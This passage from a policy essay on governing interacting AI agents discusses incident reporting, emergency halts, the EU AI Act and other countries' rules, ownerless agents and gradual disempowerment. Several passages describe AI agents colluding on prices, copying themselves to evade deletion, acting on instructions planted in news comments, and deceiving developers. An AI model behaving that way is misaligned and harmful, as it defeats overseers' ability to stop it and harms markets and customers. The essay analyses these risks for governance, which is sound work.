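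The test was harsh because the comments contained instructions to trade on the lower value, every agent saw them, and there were no human investors to buy at a bargain price. Ross and colleagues also ran each condition only three times, with models that are no longer the most capable. Still, the result is a good reason for a regulator to ask which news feeds trading agents share, as well as which models they run on.

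### Reporting duties and the attacks of autumn 2026

Organisations already have legal duties to report some failures. Few of these rules mention agents, but several could apply to them.

| Rule | What an organisation must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity | Significant incidents at important services | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
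| EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Breaches of personal data that put people at risk | 72 hours |
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Listed "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most advanced models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The deadlines are better suited to investigating a failure than to responding to an emergency. Even the fastest of these warnings could arrive a day after the organisation learned of the problem, while the flash crash was over in less than an hour.

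Authorities also have far more reports to deal with. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. There may also be fewer attacks than reports, because several customers of a shared supplier can report the same attack.

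Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency gave no comparable count. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. Ordinary precautions such as prompt software updates should therefore come before any elaborate system for joint response.

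The surge in attacks makes accidents harder to recognise. When attacks are common, a cloud firm has more reason to treat a sudden flood of requests as another attack, even if it comes from customers whose usual service has failed.

### What a joint response needs

Somebody first has to notice the pattern. In the parcel example, each shop sees about 200 refunds, which might look like a bad night, while the delivery company can see 100,000 reports of lost parcels. A shared alarm system could compare refund numbers from many shops without collecting customers' names. Existing reporting duties help little because they generally start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. They would not have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. NIS2 covers courier companies and online marketplaces but not most ordinary shops, so hundreds of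 small losses might never be reported to an authority.

The shops then need to find out whose agent sent the reports. This is easy if the delivery company signs its messages, but hard if the reports have passed through several other agents. According to Business Quarter, banks will have to trace agents' transactions in the same way. A company that reports an incident can describe what happened to it, but a duty to report doesn't give it access to another company's records.

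Once the shops find the agent's owner, the delivery company, they need to reach a person there who can read the logs and stop the agent, even at 3 am. A customer service agent that promises a reply isn't enough. The EU's NIS2 directive requires member states to have incident response teams that can operate around the clock. Those teams can pass on a warning, but the directive doesn't require everyone who runs an agent to have an emergency contact. An operator could list one on its agent's Agent Card, the public description that other agents already read to learn how to contact it. The emergency contact would need a way to verify callers, because an attacker could pose as an affected shop to get a competitor's agent shut down.

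The largest gap is the lack of a power to suspend agents across organisations. The delivery company can stop its tracking agent, and each shop can stop its own refunds, but no one can stop all the purchasing agents that are now reacting to one another. Reid and colleagues describe such failures as beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. Reporting duties rarely come with this power. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, but that procedure is too slow to stop refunds overnight. The shops and the delivery company could agree in advance that any of them may pause refunds for an hour, with a penalty for misusing the pause.

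Restoring what the agents changed takes longer than stopping them. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Stock exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades in 2010 because they held the official record of each one. The shops have no such record. If 500 of the 100,000 parcels really are missing, reversing every refund would take money from customers who are owed it. The shops need the delivery company's original scans to identify those customers. Suppliers may also have shipped replacement boots that nobody needs.

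Finally, the organisations need a report that combines their records. The shops' logs show refunds and the suppliers' logs show orders, but neither set is enough to explain why shops that never used the delivery company ran out of stock. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that, after the flash crash, staff of the two regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September. The regulators could do this because they had the legal power to collect data from every exchange.

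Existing rules on AI incidents are a weak substitute. Reports under NIS2 go to authorities, which don't normally publish them in full. California's emergency services office will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, but the law requiring them defines incidents narrowly. It counts loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, although it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

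Organisations could rehearse these steps. Breeden says the Bank is adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and wants authorities to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. Tests that involve AI developers are harder to arrange. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, observed in 2025 that no framework required or enabled developers to test how their agents interact with other developers' agents.

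### When stopping an agent does harm

Switching off an agent is also a risk once other organisations depend on it. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. A developer that suspended a widely used model because of the lost-parcel reports might also stop a hospital's booking system and a bank's fraud checks.

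A rough calculation can help staff decide whether to stop an agent. Suppose the delivery company thinks its tracking agent has a 20% chance of being faulty, and that a faulty agent would cause €1 million in wrongful refunds over the next hour. Waiting an hour then has an expected cost of €200,000. If stopping the agent for that hour would cost €50,000 in delayed parcels, the company should stop it. But if hospitals use the same agent to track urgent medicines, stopping it could do more harm than the refunds.

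Organisations can respond to a failure by pausing some actions and letting others continue. The shops could hold refunds for an hour while the tracking agent keeps running. Customers would get their money slightly later, and the hospitals would still get their medicines. Organisations can work out in advance which actions they can safely delay. They can also test whether the agents behave sensibly when one action stops and the rest continue. For example, a purchasing agent that gets no answer from a supplier might place the same order with three others.

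Backups can fail together too. Suppose ten companies use the same main cloud provider and choose the same backup, which has room for two of them. Each company tests the switch alone and succeeds. When the main provider fails, all ten switch at once and eight have no service. A regulator that sees only the ten successful tests would think the companies were well prepared, so it has to ask which backup each company plans to use and add up the demand on each provider.

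Breeden raises more expensive options for banks, such as completely separate backup systems or the ability to rebuild core systems from scratch. She also cites Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as a system that lets one institution take over another's basic functions. For a shop, the equivalent might be an agreement with a second delivery company and staff who can process refunds by hand.

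The delivery company also needs a plan for restarting its agent. If it switches the agent back on at 9 am, the agents of 500 shops may all ask about 200 parcels in the same second and overload it again. The company can instead reconnect the shops in small groups, checking the first group's refunds before reconnecting the next.

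## Dividing the work among governments, standards bodies and companies

The delivery company can restart its own agent carefully, but it can't give anyone the power to pause the agents of 500 shops and their suppliers together. Reid and colleagues describe several such gaps that no single organisation can close, and they leave lawyers and policymakers to decide who should be responsible for closing them.

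### Who could close each gap

A company can issue IDs to its own agents, but it gains nothing by issuing them to agents it doesn't control, and people who host their own agents have no issuer at all. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body could organise a general ID service with government money, but no standards body had taken this on by August 2026. The service would also need a better way to cancel IDs, because short expiry times don't suit agents that run for months.

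A reputation system needs reliable identities, because otherwise one cheat can pose as many satisfied customers. Security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, an average of about 88 agents each. Language models also give praise too much weight when they summarise agents' reports about one another, so the system would have to reward honest complaints. A marketplace can run such a system for its own sellers, but a seller it expels can start again elsewhere. A consumer authority could require large marketplaces to tell one another about proven fraud.

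Stopping agents across several platforms probably requires a new law. If a cloud company halts traffic to contain a fault, the businesses it interrupts may sue, and Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection the company would have. A legislature could decide who may order a halt and how long it may last, and protect companies that comply in good faith.

Nobody can yet monitor the whole population of agents for dangerous concentrations of ability. A marketplace operator can map which of its agents influence which others, but on the open internet each developer, cloud company and network operator sees only a part. A national AI institute could combine their statistics, though a detailed map of agents' dealings would reveal much about the agents' users. Governments could more easily require companies to share information about incidents, which companies now tend to find internally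 and keep to themselves.

Some harm has no main culprit. If every diner's assistant reserves a table at every restaurant, the bookings together do damage, though no single one does much. The restaurants could agree to charge deposits, or a city could make deposits mandatory, without deciding which assistant was to blame.

Reid and colleagues argue that shared systems are cheaper to build now than they will be once many agents depend on other systems.

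### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before language-model agents were in wide use, and the Act has no legal definition of an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls this omission deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their internal design. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents fall under the rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them, but that the Commission's thinking about agents is only preliminary. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in April that the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

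Enforcement of the EU AI Act's new transparency requirements began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Chatbots must now tell people that they are dealing with AI. The rule is about informing people, so it doesn't clearly require a customer's AI assistant to identify itself to a shop's AI returns agent.

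The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are safety-related parts of certain regulated products, and systems intended for eight listed areas such as education and employment. The returns agent probably falls outside both groups. Under draft guidelines from May, however, a general-purpose assistant would count as high-risk unless its provider, the company that puts it on the market, consistently ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service.

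An employer might buy an agent to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. A year later, most applicants might have assistants that tailor their applications to that agent. *Article 72*, as published by the European Commission, requires the agent's provider to monitor it after sale and, "where relevant", to analyse its interaction with other AI systems. The Commission's *Recital 155* page adds that these include other devices and software. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems.

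So the Act covers agents that first interact after sale, but the duty falls on the provider, which can see only its own agent's records and whatever the employer shares. This duty doesn't give it a right to inspect the applicants' assistants, and it has some room to decide when an analysis is relevant.

These duties also start later than lawmakers first planned. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the start date for systems in the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendment delayed the duties without fixing the Act.

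*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds different faults in the Act. The Act sorts AI by intended use and by the abilities of the underlying model, but an agent's risks also depend on its tools, its permissions and the other agents it interacts with. Even without those complications, the categories are hard to apply. In one study of 106 uses of AI, experts left nearly 40% without a conclusive classification. The provider of the screening agent must make human oversight possible, for example with a stop button, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the employer to set up every measure the provider recommends. Providers must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their system, which is difficult when several agents contributed to the harm.

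A voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models comes closer to addressing the problem, because it lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk developers should consider. It also mentions ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifiers and shared communication protocols, but doesn't require developers to adopt any of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the 24 signatories, while Meta has refused to sign.

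Enforcement is split as well. If a German company builds the screening agent on another company's model, a national authority generally supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If an applicant's assistant comes from the company that trained its model, the AI Office supervises both the assistant and the model. Investigating the two agents together would therefore require at least two authorities to cooperate.

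The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom work on safety or enforcement. METR, which mostly studies the risks of agents, had about 30. Gardhouse and colleagues put pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information companies already submit under the Act, because no single company can see the whole ecosystem.

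Regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act, where companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, are one promising place to study how agents interact. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists 2 August 2027 as the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox running. A regulator could invite the screening agent's provider and the makers of several popular assistants to test their systems together, though the Act doesn't require this.

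### What other governments have done

The United States relies mainly on voluntary standards and state laws. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, encourages companies to develop standards for secure agents that can work with one another. California and New York have passed laws that place duties on large developers of the most advanced models. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these laws don't require regulators to predict how people will use an agent. But the laws can miss a highly capable agent from a small company.

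Congress has been considering rules for powerful models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A power to block one model would be of limited use against a failure among agents that run on five different models, each acceptable on its own.

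Britain has left much of the work to existing regulators. As of April, for example, the financial regulators had not yet used their powers over critical suppliers. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a programme called Scaling Trust, which Reid and colleagues cite as one of the efforts to build test environments where agents compete and collaborate.

Singapore's framework for agents and the cyber-security guidance from Australia and its partners both cover how agents should interact, but neither is binding. Reid and colleagues' study doesn't commit Australia's government to any action either.

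China has had binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public since 2023, and for labelling AI-generated content since September 2025. These rules mostly concern content and the duties of service providers, so they could apply to a company that runs an agent without covering what happens when two agents interact.

| Measure | Binding? | Covers interaction between agents? |
|---|---|---|
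| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, in monitoring after sale, where relevant |
| EU code of practice for advanced models | No | Yes, as a source of risk |
| NIST's agent standards initiative | No | Yes, through standards for working together |
| California and New York laws on advanced models | Yes, for large developers | Not directly |
| Britain's powers over critical suppliers | Once the Treasury designates a supplier | Not directly |
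| Singapore's framework for agents | No | Yes, in detail |
| Cyber-security guidance from Australia and partners | No | Yes, in detail |
| China's generative AI and labelling rules | Yes | Not directly |

The most detailed advice on interactions between agents is voluntary, while most of the binding rules were designed for a single model, service or supplier. The main exception is the EU's monitoring duty, which doesn't apply yet.

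### An agent with no traceable owner

Reid and colleagues expect governance on the open internet to be polycentric, meaning that several independent authorities act in the same area and none is in overall charge. The alternative is central licensing, in which one authority decides which agents or operators may run.

Suppose an agent sells boots that don't exist to customers in France and Japan. It runs on a model that anyone can download, rents servers in Brazil with a stolen card and receives payments through an American company. Its owner may be hiding or may have forgotten about it.

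Under polycentric governance, the server company can close the account, the payment company can freeze the money and marketplaces can remove the listings, each without waiting for the others. The first to notice can therefore limit the damage quickly. But the agent needs only one company willing to host it. If it can try ten server companies, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will accept it.

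Licensing would help by requiring server companies to check their customers and giving them a clear legal reason to refuse this agent. It wouldn't stop the agent directly, because its owner would never apply for a licence. If the rule raised each company's chance of turning the agent away to 99%, the chance that the agent finds a host would fall to about 10%. A few permissive countries can undo much of this benefit. If two of the ten companies were in countries without the rule and stayed at 90%, the agent's chance of finding a host would be about 25%.

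The problem is worse if the agent can copy itself. A server company in Brazil might delete one copy on Monday and a company in Canada might delete another on Wednesday, but by then the first copy's replacement is running elsewhere. The companies would have to delete the copies at the same time, which is difficult without somebody to coordinate them.

Licensing every agent would also burden harmless ones. A student who writes an agent to check train times would need permission, and a mistake by the licensing authority could shut down thousands of honest businesses. Mistakes by independent authorities have narrower effects, since a marketplace that wrongly bans an agent can ban it only from that marketplace.

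For this problem, it seems better to regulate the few services a dishonest agent can't easily do without, and leave most agents unlicensed. Banks already have to check who their customers are, and server companies could have a similar duty for customers who rent a lot of computing power. A named authority could also have the power to order several companies to act together. The EU already has part of such a system. In some circumstances, its authorities can ask online services to restrict access to the interfaces through which people use an AI system.

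Polycentric governance works best where an organisation can protect itself without help, as a shop can by controlling its own refunds, and worst where one careless company can keep an agent running for everyone.

### Cooperation between countries

*Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) draws on interviews with people at AI companies and research organisations to identify five unresolved issues, including disputes across borders. Mohanty, the lead writer of India's AI governance guidelines, wants national AI safety institutes to lead an open process for setting standards on identifying agents and attributing their actions when several are involved. The institutes have technical staff and existing ties with one another, but most can't compel a company to follow a standard.

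In 2025, the institutes' international network also held its third joint testing exercise, the first to focus on agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cyber-security. The main purpose was to improve testing methods, including for agents working in different languages. The exercise was joint because several institutes took part in testing an agent, not because they tested several organisations' agents together.

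The second kind of test would need what Reid and colleagues call a multi-participant arena. Companies would enter their agents in a permanent test environment, where the agents would interact over long periods, and everyone would share the results. The institutes could host one, since a company may be more willing to send its agent to a public body than to a competitor. The institutes would have to protect trade secrets and stop companies from entering agents that behave better than the ones they sell.

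Countries agree more about the risks than about who should act on them. More than 30 countries back the *International AI Safety Report*, but it doesn't require any of them to change their laws. Reid and colleagues note that its 2026 edition greatly expanded its discussion of agents. The report warns that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail and that interactions among agents add further risks.

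### Build, reform, slow down or wait

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, call for investing as seriously in the rules and incentives of agents' shared environment as in aligning individual models. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back with empty holds, and ten carry on and return with a catch. If this happens every day, the careful captains lose money and may stop turning back. Better captains wouldn't solve the problem for long, because the harbour's incentives would still favour those who ignore the warnings.

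The example also shows why identifying agents matters. Suppose an illegal catch is worth €1,000 and inspectors find one offender in five. A fine has to exceed €5,000 to make the trip unprofitable on average. If they find one in 100, it has to exceed €100,000, and if nobody can trace the owner, no fine is large enough. An agent that refuses to collude on prices is in the same position as the careful captains unless somebody can identify and punish the agents that collude.

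Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on reforming existing institutions and making society resilient. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend largely on changes in people and organisations. They call resilience the most neglected defence. The best argument for resilience is that it doesn't require knowing which agents are dangerous. A shop that pays refunds only to the original card is protected whether the request comes from a fraudster, a confused assistant or an agent with no owner. Existing courts and regulators also have legal powers and experience that a new agency might need years to acquire.

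This approach is less convincing where no existing institution has the necessary power. For example, shops couldn't halt their suppliers' agents even if they were better run. Kapoor and colleagues call for institutional reform, so they could accept a new emergency power. If so, they disagree with Bariach and Law mainly about how many new institutions and powers will be needed to govern agents, and how soon.

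Other people want to slow AI development until safeguards catch up. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but opposes a general pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's leaders for limits that a company could exceed only after showing adequate safeguards.

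The case for slowing down is that AI changes faster than institutions do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The EU's amendment delayed its first high-risk duties by 16 months. If METR's rate continued, task length would grow about 22-fold during that delay. Rules designed for today's agents could be out of date by the time they take effect.

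Slowing AI development would do less to prevent failures among agents that already exist. Agents can multiply quickly even if no developer releases a better model, and they don't need a better model to form a price cartel or make a flood of bookings. Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it to build the missing systems. A 90-day wait could let evaluators find a dangerous ability in a new model, but it is too short to set up an international identity service.

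People who warn against early rules can point to the AI Act. Legislators designed its categories for one kind of technology, and regulators are now trying to fit agents into them. Compulsory rules can also favour large companies. A compliance cost of €200,000 a year would be 10% of revenue for a company that earns €2 million, but 0.01% for one that earns €2 billion. Large companies may also help to write the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues mention concerns that several American developers had privileged access while experts were drafting the EU code. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture".

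If governments wait to set rules, however, the behavior of the most popular agents and the protocols of the largest companies will become the standard, and these may be just as hard to replace as a bad law.

Governments can avoid much of this dilemma by starting with rules that are useful under almost any design and easy to repeal. Neither a duty to report incidents nor legal protection for emergency halts forces anyone to use a particular protocol. A compulsory ID format is much riskier. Exempting small companies would ease the burden of reporting, but the exemption should not cover those whose agents can do serious damage.

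### If institutions stop needing people

All these proposals assume that governments and markets will keep serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they may not. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers. This dependence gives people influence, even when their votes or legal rights are weak. If AI can do most of the work, institutions will have less reason to respond to people.

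Suppose a government raises €100 billion a year, of which €60 billion comes from taxes on wages. If a tenth of the workforce goes on strike for a year, the government loses about €6 billion. After widespread automation, taxes on wages might bring in €10 billion and taxes on AI companies €90 billion. The same strike would then cost the government about €1 billion, and it would have much more to fear from an AI company that threatened to leave.

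This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power. A ministry that lets agents decide benefit claims saves money, and a company that replaces its managers with agents can undercut one that doesn't, so those that hold back fall behind. The changes can also reinforce one another, because companies that control more of the economy can influence laws and public opinion. Reid and colleagues add that people may also lose control over their own lives, a loss that a company's risk assessment barely covers.

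Having votes and property might not be enough to let people tax AI companies and live well on the proceeds. Both depend on courts, officials and police to uphold them, and agents might be doing much of that work. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and still answers to its voters, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country. Many other oil states have been much less responsive to their citizens.

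Another reply is that AI systems loyal to their users would warn them and help them resist. A citizen's assistant could explain a proposed law, find others who object and draft a joint complaint. This could give people more power than they have now. But loyal assistants may also advise business owners to automate before their competitors do, even if all the owners would prefer that nobody did. Loyalty would be enough only if the assistants could also help their users make and keep agreements with each other.

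A third reply is that such a change would be slow enough for people to notice and reverse. Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisations change more slowly than technology gives this some support. But whether people can reverse it depends on whether they can still do the work without agents. If a benefits office still has staff who can decide claims themselves, and claimants can still make them reconsider, the government can change course after a bad year. If the last of those staff left ten years earlier, the government would first have to train new ones, and might have only the agents to train them.
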